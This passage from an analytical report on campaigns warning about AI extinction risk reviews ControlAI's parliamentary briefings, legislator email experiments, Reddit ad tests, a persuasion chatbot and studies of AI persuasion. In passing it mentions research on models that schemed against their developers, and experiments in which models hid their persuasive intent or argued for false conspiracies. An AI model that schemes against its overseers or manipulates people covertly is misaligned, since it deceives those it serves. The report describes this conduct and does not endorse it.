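Of the 30 convinced legislators, 18 sign (60%), as do 3.5 of the 70 unconvinced ones (5%). That makes 21.5 signatories, 84% of whom are convinced. Praise barely moves the campaigner's estimate from the initial 30%, because an unconvinced legislator can give it without risk. Signing is riskier, since opponents and reporters can ask about it later. García Martínez also looks for introductions to colleagues and for offers to sponsor events in Parliament, which take up a legislator's time or goodwill.

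Signatures are still imperfect evidence that legislators are convinced. A legislator may sign as a favour to a colleague, or because no constituent is likely to notice. Others may be convinced but refuse to sign. Ministers, for example, cannot publicly oppose government policy.

### An email experiment in 2021

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best-controlled evidence on how legislators respond to messages about AI, a field experiment from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six emails. Each email paired one of three kinds of content (a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank) with one of two frames (economic and technological competition, or ethics).

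Schiff and Schiff describe two of the stories in an article about the experiment. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert emails offered fact sheets, and the control email linked to the think tank's website. All six emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

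Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, in relative terms. If 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, for example, 12.8% would have engaged with expert information and 13.4% with a story. With about 2,400 offices per kind of content, the experiment could then have reliably detected a difference of about 2.4 percentage points, four times the 0.6-point gap between the two. Stories therefore did as well as expert information, but the results don't show that they did better.

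The two frames also did equally well among legislators of both parties. Legislatures engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and when they had more staff and resources. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the second pattern, because an email is least likely to reach the legislatures with the least access to information.

A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious, but not that the legislator agreed. Part of the increase may also have come from the links themselves, since a news story or a fact sheet is more inviting than an organisation's home page. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and none of the emails was about extinction.

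Stories may help on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use. But the researchers sent them to policymakers they had already identified as champions of the issue, and extinction from AI had hardly any champions in 2021.

### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

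In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in Washington in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash got many of the meetings by sending a short email to staff who handled technology policy. The staff asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is, and wanted to know how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

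Few staffers dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Akash had expected them to. Many seemed worried but had no plans to work on the problem, and they didn't expect their member of Congress to either. Voters similarly worry about the risk without making it a priority. About one office in ten was considering introducing legislation or taking a central role in someone else's.

As in London, politeness made the meetings hard to judge, so Akash paid attention to which staff shared drafts, sent further questions or introduced him to colleagues. Two of these introductions were to members of Congress. By the end, about four staffers cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance. Three were Democrats and one was a Republican. Akash thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

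Many staffers asked for draft legislation, and Akash had none. The main document, a response to a government consultation, ran to more than 20 pages. Akash later regretted not having bill text and a one-page summary from the start. Akash would also now put more emphasis on loss of control, which was only one item in a longer list of dangers. The friendly reception is therefore weak evidence about how staff respond to the argument about misaligned goals.

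In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills before Congress as of December 2026 on the most advanced AI systems, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has given congressional offices in both parties a draft bill banning superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity. A campaigner who repeated the 2023 meetings today would meet staff who have heard much more about the subject, some of whom already have a bill to defend.

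### ControlAI's briefing, step by step

ControlAI's British campaign began with cold outreach. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. Writing to parliamentarians without a known interest worked better than expected. The advice is to keep following up, because a busy legislator who ignores two emails may answer the third. It is also to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. Two people from ControlAI led most of the briefings.

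García Martínez opens the briefing by appealing to authority, because a young organisation's policy adviser who says "AI poses an extinction risk" may be asked "How so?" and has little standing to answer. García Martínez quotes the 2023 statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, then hands over the list of signatories. Legislators scan it and recognise names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is there. García Martínez admits to having been surprised that the people building the technology had signed, and asks what is driving their concern.

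Appeals to authority did badly in the Engagious and AI Impacts tests, but those results may not apply to ControlAI's opening. The focus-group scripts used executives' warnings as a reason to believe in the danger. ControlAI's list includes scientists as well as executives, and its purpose is to get the audience to listen to the explanation that follows. An opening can do that without convincing them of the danger. Nobody has tested ControlAI's order against one that starts with the explanation.

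The briefing next explains that AI is "grown, not built", so developers cannot tell how it will behave by reading lines of code. It then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials in several phases, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The briefing argues that if AI is comparably risky, it should face comparable rules. García Martínez states this as a formal argument with two premises, that AI resembles these sectors and that they have strict standards, and notes that an opponent has to deny one of them.

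The first premise is easier to attack. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but no accepted test can show that a highly capable AI system will behave well in every situation. Requiring proof of safety might therefore, in effect, ban the most advanced systems. Many campaigners would welcome that, but a legislator who agrees to "the same rules as for aircraft" may not realise that they could amount to a ban. A legislator may also spend the meeting discussing bridges instead of AI.

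To make loss of control less abstract, García Martínez showed research on models that schemed against their developers in tests, a two-minute video about it and an article from The Times. The briefings also used press cuttings, which legislators often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. The cuttings and the poll show legislators that the public would support action. Since then, campaigners have also been able to cite the break-in at Hugging Face as an example from outside the laboratory. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, on how far she had to scroll through her news to find reports of the break-in.

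The briefing ends with a request to sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

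The statement is easier to sign because it mentions extinction only when reporting what other people have said. That report is true even if those people are wrong, so someone who worries about national security but thinks extinction is far-fetched could sign without contradiction. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people want regulation and regard superintelligence as a security threat, but not how many of them also believe it could kill everyone.

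### Objections and replies

When a legislator says only "that won't happen", García Martínez asks questions until the legislator explains the belief behind the remark. The replies below are García Martínez's, except the one about China, which is Miotti's.

| Objection | Reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists give the same warning, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out | Sincere people can still be wrong |
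| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? | How often they would fail in this case |
| Governments couldn't even control social media | Nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now | Whether governments would do better this time |
| China will build it anyway | Superintelligence endangers every country, so a national ban needs an international agreement | Whether China would agree and keep to it |

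Most of these replies are good at keeping a conversation going. The one about boards, for example, gets a legislator to concede that boards sometimes fail, but that falls far short of showing that they would let a catastrophe happen. The reply about social media turns a defeatist remark into a reason for urgency, but it gives someone who doubts that governments can regulate technology no reason to change their mind.

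### Changing a fifth of the pitch

ControlAI keeps revising its briefing. As a rule of thumb, García Martínez keeps 80% of the pitch the same and uses the other 20% to try new arguments, examples or angles, so as to keep what works while looking for something better. New material goes first to legislators' staff, because mistakes do less harm there and staff ask more questions and are more open about what they haven't understood. In meetings with legislators, García Martínez watches for when they write something down, and also keeps a notebook of questions and comments.

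The rule keeps a campaign from discarding a working pitch after one bad meeting. It also makes changes easier to interpret, because fewer things differ between briefings. But most of the feedback is ambiguous. A legislator who makes a note may be recording a good point, a doubt or a reminder to call someone back. García Martínez also advises against building the pitch around passing events, since questions about them soon go out of date.

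### How many legislators signed

By mid-May 2025, according to García Martínez, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met and asked to support the statement had done so. Later figures are higher. People had initially told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement.

| Date | Supporters in UK legislatures | Share of those briefed who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Not given | About 1 in 3 |
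| January 2026 | More than 110 | About 1 in 2 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 48.5% |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Not given |

The May 2026 figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The 48.5% covers only people who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign at the time. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 probably came by other routes, such as email.

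The rise from one in three to almost one in two could mean the pitch improved. If the two rates are comparable, about 23 of the first 70 people signed, and about 55 of the next 90 (roughly 60%). But some of the first 70 may have taken longer to decide. Later recruits could see a long list of colleagues who had already signed, which makes signing safer, and some came through introductions from supporters. AI was also in the news more.

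### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months with the results of eight other British campaigns and concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. Three of the eight also collected the names of individual parliamentarians who supported a specific demand. Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted binding climate targets. The rates per staff member below are calculated from the post's figures.

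| Campaign | Names | Time | Names per year | Staff working on parliament | Names per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The post says that ControlAI won more names per staff member than Zero Hour, but the post's estimate of Zero Hour's staff is too rough to support that. ControlAI's lead in speed also depends on who is counted. The People's Pledge figure covers only MPs, and ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year. That is well behind the People's Pledge and level with Zero Hour, which won 192 MPs in five and a half years.

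The comparison also favours ControlAI because the most willing legislators tend to sign first, so a campaign's first 16 months should look better than another's average over several years. ControlAI's count grew by about 15 between January and May 2026, and at the end of July Ahmed still reported "more than 125". Staff may have moved on to other work by then, including drafting a bill.

The remaining campaigns are harder to compare. One collected pledges from local councillors, another from voters, and others counted members of parliamentary groups, though membership is a much weaker commitment than a pledge. The post argues that ControlAI started with none of the advantages these campaigns had, such as founders with political connections, famous supporters or existing public sympathy. That is mostly fair, since hardly any legislator anywhere had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction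 from AI. But ControlAI did bring to its meetings a list of famous signatories and a poll showing 87% support for safety rules.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped found. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and recommended that donors give it more money. They declare the conflict of interest at the top of the post and invite criticism. They acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the parliamentarians would have reached similar views without a briefing. The raw counts are probably sound, because ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, but the choice of campaigns and the conclusion deserve more caution.

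### Which part of the briefing worked

A rate of 48.5% can't show whether the list of experts, the comparison with aircraft or the briefers' friendly manner persuaded anyone. Everyone heard roughly the same pitch, so there is no comparison group. Legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are also more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Some might have signed without a briefing, as others did, if ControlAI had just sent them the statement.

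The effect of a briefing can be tested with a comparison group. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment by Adam Zelizer, who worked for a caucus in a southern US state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. About 19 legislators heard the briefing on any one bill and about 56 did not, so he could compare the two groups' positions. Every legislator still got a meeting, which makes the design easier to use where good relations matter.

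ControlAI could randomise its invitations when it enters a new legislature. Suppose it wrote to a random half of a 650-member chamber in spring and to the other half in autumn. By summer, perhaps 10% of the first half would have signed, compared with 2% of the second. With 325 members in each half, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, whether or not they accepted, because members who accept differ from those who don't. Members also talk to one another, and ControlAI asks them for introductions, so some of the effect would reach the half still waiting.

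Finding out which part of the pitch matters is much harder. If ControlAI had put the list of experts first in half of its 160 meetings and last in the other half, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more in the share who signed. Reordering a briefing is unlikely to have that large an effect. Staff meetings could provide more data, and a campaign could measure staffers' understanding by asking them a week later to explain the argument in their own words.

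### From a signature to a law

ControlAI starts with a cold email, then seeks a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament. lgonza counted 20 public statements and two debates in the House of Lords by May 2026. In March, 11 MPs backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

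Supporters of the same statement can also want different things from the government. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, as well as serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible if the investment goes into specialised systems. But Karnofsky worried that people who hear that AI is both powerful and dangerous will act mainly on the first point. A legislator's signature can't show which point they will act on when the two conflict.

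On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. This time ControlAI had the text ready, having written it with a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Their request was more specific than the campaign statement and went against the government's position, so these signatures are stronger evidence of commitment than the original 125.

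The government said the bill was not the right approach. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, backbench bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Parliament set the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were still open to narrower measures against risks to national security. Those risks are the part of the campaign statement that a legislator can accept without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

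## Advertisements and chatbots as quick tests

An advertisement can show a message to thousands of people in a few days, while a briefing for a legislator takes weeks to arrange and produces only one reaction, which may be polite rather than candid. A chatbot can respond to each person's objections. The AI Safety and Governance Fund has tried both advertisements and chatbots.

### One test on Reddit

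Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of communities, each about a particular subject. To run a test there, a campaign writes several versions of a post, chooses which communities or countries to target, and pays for impressions (the number of times a post is shown). It then compares how many people click on, vote on and share each version, and reads the comments for objections and misunderstandings. Finally, it rewrites the post and runs it again.

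Suppose a campaign spends $100 on each of two versions of an ad, one that opens with the trillions of numbers inside an AI system and one that opens with the monkey analogy. At ten cents a click, each version gets 1,000 clicks. If 4% of impressions lead to a click, each version needs 25,000 impressions. The margin of error on the difference between the two click-through rates is then about 0.35 percentage points, so $200 is enough to measure clicks quite precisely.

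The Fund's own figures are impressive. Manifund's *Testing and spreading messages to reduce AI x-risk* gave the price per click in late 2024, and the Fund posted the other results on Manifund around early 2025. The table's click-through benchmark comes from AIGSI × AISGF, a later website the Fund shares with a partner organisation.

| Measure | The Fund's advertisements | Ordinary Reddit advertisements |
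|---|---|---|
| Impressions that lead to a click | 3–5%, and up to 15% in some audiences | 0.2–0.6% |
| Cost per click | About $0.10 | Not given |
| Votes that are upvotes | About 75% | Almost always under 50% |
| Clickers who press "share" | 5–6% | Not given |

The Fund preferred Reddit to Twitter because Twitter's numbers were too noisy. It checked this by running nonsensical advertisements. This was sensible, because if people engage with gibberish on a platform, their engagement with a serious message there is not evidence that they read it. Reddit also lets people downvote an advertisement and, if the advertiser leaves comments open against Reddit's advice, explain what they dislike about it. However, the Fund could not target people by age or gender on Reddit, which makes it hard to learn which message suits which audience.

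These results show interest and approval but don't show that anyone changed their mind, as the Fund acknowledged in early 2025. On its website, the Fund later made the stronger claim that, judging by comments, it is convincing people. But few readers comment, and those who do may not be typical. Upvotes are also ambiguous, because people who already fear AI will upvote a post they agree with.

### What a changed mind costs

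A campaign can work out what it pays for each person it persuades:

cost per changed mind = cost per click / share of readers who change their mind

At $0.10 a click, each changed mind costs $5 if 2% of readers change their view and $50 if 0.2% do. Nobody knows the Fund's true rate, so we can't judge from the low price per click whether its advertising is cost-effective. Choosing the advertisement with the cheapest clicks can even be a mistake. A post that costs $0.30 a click and persuades 2% of its readers costs $15 per changed mind, while one that costs $0.10 a click and persuades 0.2% costs $50.

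Measuring such low rates takes very large samples. A randomised test needs about a million people in each group to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points in a belief that half of people already hold.

Public health campaigns have come close to samples of that size by pooling their tests. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram advertisements about Covid vaccines. The campaigns spent $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people, at a cost of about 1.9 cents per person. On average, the advertisements raised the share of people who gave a favourable survey answer by 0.55 percentage points, which works out to about $3.41 per person influenced.

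That price may not apply to AI risk. The vaccine advertisements had their largest effect on whether people knew how to get vaccinated, where they raised favourable answers by 1.23 points. They had no significant average effect on willingness to be vaccinated. Persuading people that AI could cause extinction is probably harder than telling them how to get vaccinated.

The number of people a campaign can reach matters too, as Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A very persuasive post achieves little if only a few small communities click on it.

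### Who sees which advertisement

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains why two advertisements from the same buyer often reach different kinds of people on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Each time a user is due to see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on Meta's estimate of how likely the user is to respond, so its software may find a different audience for each advertisement.

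In the invented example below, two advertisements are equally appealing. Curious people click on either one 10% of the time, and everyone else clicks 2% of the time.

| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Curious people in the audience | 50% | 25% |
| Click-through rate | 6% | 4% |

A seems 50% better than B, but only because the platform showed it to more curious people.

Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences are in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare advertisements. For each characteristic, they divided the difference between two audiences' averages by the characteristic's standard deviation, and counted a result above 0.2 as meaningful. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences were meaningful by this measure. Only 0.16% were in 3,204 lift tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group that Meta prevents from seeing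 it. In a lift test, Meta runs the same auction for both groups and removes the advertisement at the last moment for the control group, so its software can't select a different kind of person for each.

Four of the five researchers work for Meta, at least part-time, and they describe uneven delivery in A/B tests as intentional. This makes sense for an advertiser who will keep using the platform and wants to know how an advertisement performs with the audience the software finds for it. The Fund, however, wants lessons that apply elsewhere. In the discussion under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post about the Fund's chatbot, Mikhail Samin says that testing on many narrow audiences is a way to work out what would make a good Super Bowl commercial. But television has no software to find the right viewers for each version.

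Burtch and colleagues recommend that advertisers make delivery more even by giving every version the same audience, budget, bids, schedule and placement, and by asking the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to act. In 20 tests with close to these settings and about one impression per person, they found little or no sign that the versions reached different audiences. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment that also spent enough, over several weeks, to reach nearly everyone in its chosen audience, so the software could exclude few people. Reddit's software may work differently from Meta's, so advertisers there would have to check whether delivery is even.

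Even with identical audiences, people click on what makes them curious. A headline that withholds the key fact may attract more clicks than one that states it, although people who scroll past the second headline have still learned the fact.

### Better tests on the same platforms

A lift study that includes a survey comes closer to measuring persuasion. The platform randomly withholds the advertisement from some users, then asks both groups the same question. Reddit offers such studies, and Kantar, a market research company, runs surveys using Reddit's randomised trial tools. According to MrWeb, Reddit launched its own version for "managed advertisers", so a small nonprofit may not qualify.

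A single lift study is still likely to be too small to detect a typical effect. The vaccine experiments averaged 1,861 survey answers each, enough to detect an effect of about 6 points, but the average effect was about a tenth of that. Of the 819 experiments, 99 found an effect at the 10% significance level, and about 82 would have done so by chance if none of the advertisements had worked.

A campaign can also send everyone who clicks to its own website and show each visitor one of two explanations at random, so the platform's software doesn't influence who reads which. But visitors must then answer a question. If 5% did, collecting 1,600 answers per explanation would take 64,000 clicks and cost $6,400 at the Fund's prices. A test of that size would cost roughly $5,000 on Prolific at the price Noah Wilson paid. The people who stay to answer may also differ between the two explanations. Advertisements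 are therefore a cheap way to find out which openings attract attention and which objections people raise, but they lose their price advantage when a campaign wants to measure belief.

### The Fund's chatbot

In autumn 2025 the Fund released a chatbot for people who doubt that AI will kill everyone. Visitors type a question or counterargument, and the chatbot replies using a large body of background text on AI safety. It also asks for their age and profession, both to tailor its explanations and to learn which arguments work with whom. Mikhail Samin (2025), in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, says that he explains the risk in much the same way in person, by using people's questions to work out what information they lack. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone that the existential risk is real.)

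A chatbot can collect objections that an advertisement would miss, because sceptics who scroll past an advertisement don't say why. The ratings users give the chatbot are less informative. After a reply, it asks "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". Samin reported 24 answers in October 2025, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund concludes on its website that users on average "moved nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

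The ratings do not support that conclusion, because the question is about helpfulness and only the top of the scale mentions changing one's mind. Someone who found the reply clear but still disagrees might reasonably choose 5. Someone who was already convinced might choose 8 for a good explanation or 0 because nothing changed. At least one person chose 0 for that reason, and Samin says that most of the zeros came from people who were already convinced or belonged to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Visitors who came from advertisements gave a noticeably higher average rating. However, they had already shown interest by clicking, and the results exclude anyone who left without rating a reply.

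A reader suggested asking 300 people on Prolific the Existential Risk Observatory's question about causes of extinction before and after they use the chatbot. Samin liked the idea, though the test would also need a control group.

Getting people to start a conversation costs more than getting them to click. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the chatbot. In their survey experiment on immigration, support was still about 5 points higher five weeks after a conversation. If conversations that began with an advertisement worked as well, persuading one voter would cost about $74.

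The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, but they assumed that a video has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

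The best evidence on whether a conversation with AI leads to action comes from two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers assigned each participant a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. An AI model then tried to persuade most participants to sign their petition, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

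The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects, but the researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. They also told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade people. A campaign that is open about its purpose, as the Fund is, might be less successful.

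The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

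Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation in either experiment between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The correlations are based on only 15 and 8 versions of the conversation, too few to rule out a moderate link. The result still conflicts with the review of 317 persuasion studies, in which attitudes were a good guide to which messages would change behaviour. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore test its messages by counting signatures if it can.

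Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The Fund's chatbot relies on explanation and is meant for sceptics, so it may suit the Fund's aim of spreading understanding. A campaign that wants more signatures might do better to contact people who are already worried and help them act.

Conversation seems to change attitudes more than a written message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI model shifted British adults' political views 41% to 52% more than reading an AI-written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If a chatbot about AI risk lost its effect at the same rate, each change of mind that lasted a month would cost about two and a half times as much as each immediate one.

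### Whether a persuasive chatbot is evidence

If a chatbot convinces many people that AI could cause extinction, that is evidence for the claim only if the chatbot would have done worse had the claim been false. A supporter might still take its success as a sign that the argument is sound. The Fund's joint website says that its side wins when both sides can present their arguments.

AI models can persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, the model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People also rated the arguments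 for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

One reason may be that much of AI's persuasive power comes from the amount of information it supplies. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models changed people's political views more than elite debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to the speed and length of human replies, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. A reader who can't answer a long reply may give in to it without finding its argument sound.

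People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science and logic questions with an AI model. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-correct model 67% of the time and an always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time. Users of the Fund's chatbot can't get such feedback, because nobody can give them the correct answer about extinction.

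Persuasion is more informative when it is honest. When Costello and colleagues told a model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11. Samin says the Fund worked hard to make its chatbot give only correct and valid arguments, though he considers only about a third of its replies "basically perfect". Telling a model to be accurate helps less when the disputed claims are predictions, which nobody can check against the facts. When one reader said that building superhuman AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that humanity should stop, the Fund's chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded.

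Another reader asked whether AI would be just as good at convincing people that the risk is small. To test this, the Fund could give the same model equally good background material for each side and the same instruction to be accurate. It would randomly assign people to talk to a version that argues the risk is large, one that argues it is small, or both in turn, and have experts from each camp check the chatbots' answers for errors. If the warnings still persuaded people after they had heard the best counterarguments, that would give some support to the Fund's claim that its side wins a fair debate. The result would still only show which case ordinary people find stronger, and they could be wrong about the risk.

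## Running short cycles of testing and revision

Advertisements, survey panels and conversations are useful at different stages of developing a message. A small group that recruits people online could combine them in a cycle of about a month. The times below are rough estimates.

| Stage | What the group does | Time | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Writes down the idea, the outcome and what would disqualify a winner | 1 day | Nothing yet |
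| 2. Write | Drafts 10 to 20 versions and checks every factual claim | 3 days | Factual errors |
| 3. Screen | Shows each version to about 100 people and asks some of them to explain it back | 3 days | Confusing passages, and differences of about 20 points |
| 4. Compare | Randomly assigns 1,600 people to each of three survivors and a control group | 1 week | Differences of about 3 points |
| 5. Retest | Compares the winner with a control group, using 1,600 new people for each | 1 week | An effect of about 3 points |
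| 6. Release | Publishes the winner | 1 day | Nothing yet |
| 7. Watch | Reads comments, tracks responses and surveys the retest group again | 1 month, alongside the next cycle | New objections, large falls in response and fading effects |

The 3-point figures are lower than the usual 5 for groups of this size because they assume that the group also asks its question beforehand and that the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. At the price Noah Wilson paid on Prolific, the comparison and the retest would together cost about $15,000.

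With 100 readers per version, the screening stage can't rank messages of similar quality, so the group should use it to drop versions that people misunderstand and keep a varied set of the rest. Reddit advertisements are a cheaper way to screen opening lines. Language models can help draft messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did.

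The group should test the winning message from each cycle against new versions in the next. Each new version should change only part of that message, as ControlAI does with its pitch.

### Why judgement is not enough

The cycle is worth paying for because even experienced campaigners can't reliably pick the best message by reading the drafts. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages about political issues and asked people who work in politics to predict them. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and the more experienced ones were no more accurate than the rest.

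Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. An experienced campaigner's opinion may therefore help screen messages, but it is a poor substitute for comparing them in a test.

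Testing is only worthwhile if some messages are better than others. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The analysis used the complete archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

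| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Typical spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, with the variation from sampling error removed. (The 1.4 is a correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which changes none of the conclusions.) On average the spread was about half the size of the effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average persuaded about 50% more people than an average one. In absolute terms, that was a difference of about a point or less.

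The researchers also looked for features that made advertisements work, such as a negative tone, an emotional appeal or a particular kind of speaker. In 39 comparisons, only one feature, how "pushy" the advertisement was, had a consistent and statistically significant effect in every set of elections where they measured it. That effect was on how favourably people saw a candidate, and pushiness did not reliably predict their vote. A campaign on AI risk should therefore be wary of general rules such as "lead with a story", including rules from its own earlier tests.

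In the researchers' simulations, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million won the most votes when they spent roughly 10% to 13% of the budget on testing. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford to run larger tests and show the winning advertisement to more people. The advertisements supported Democratic candidates. The simulations assumed that the best advertisement in a survey would keep its relative advantage on television, where the researchers estimate that effects are about a hundredth as large.

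Groups that warn about AI often have far less money. When the AI Safety and Governance Fund had raised about $23,000, a tenth of that would have paid for answers from fewer than 1,500 people, too few for even one group in the comparison stage. Small organisations could pool their money to test their messages in one large experiment and share the results.

### The winner's error

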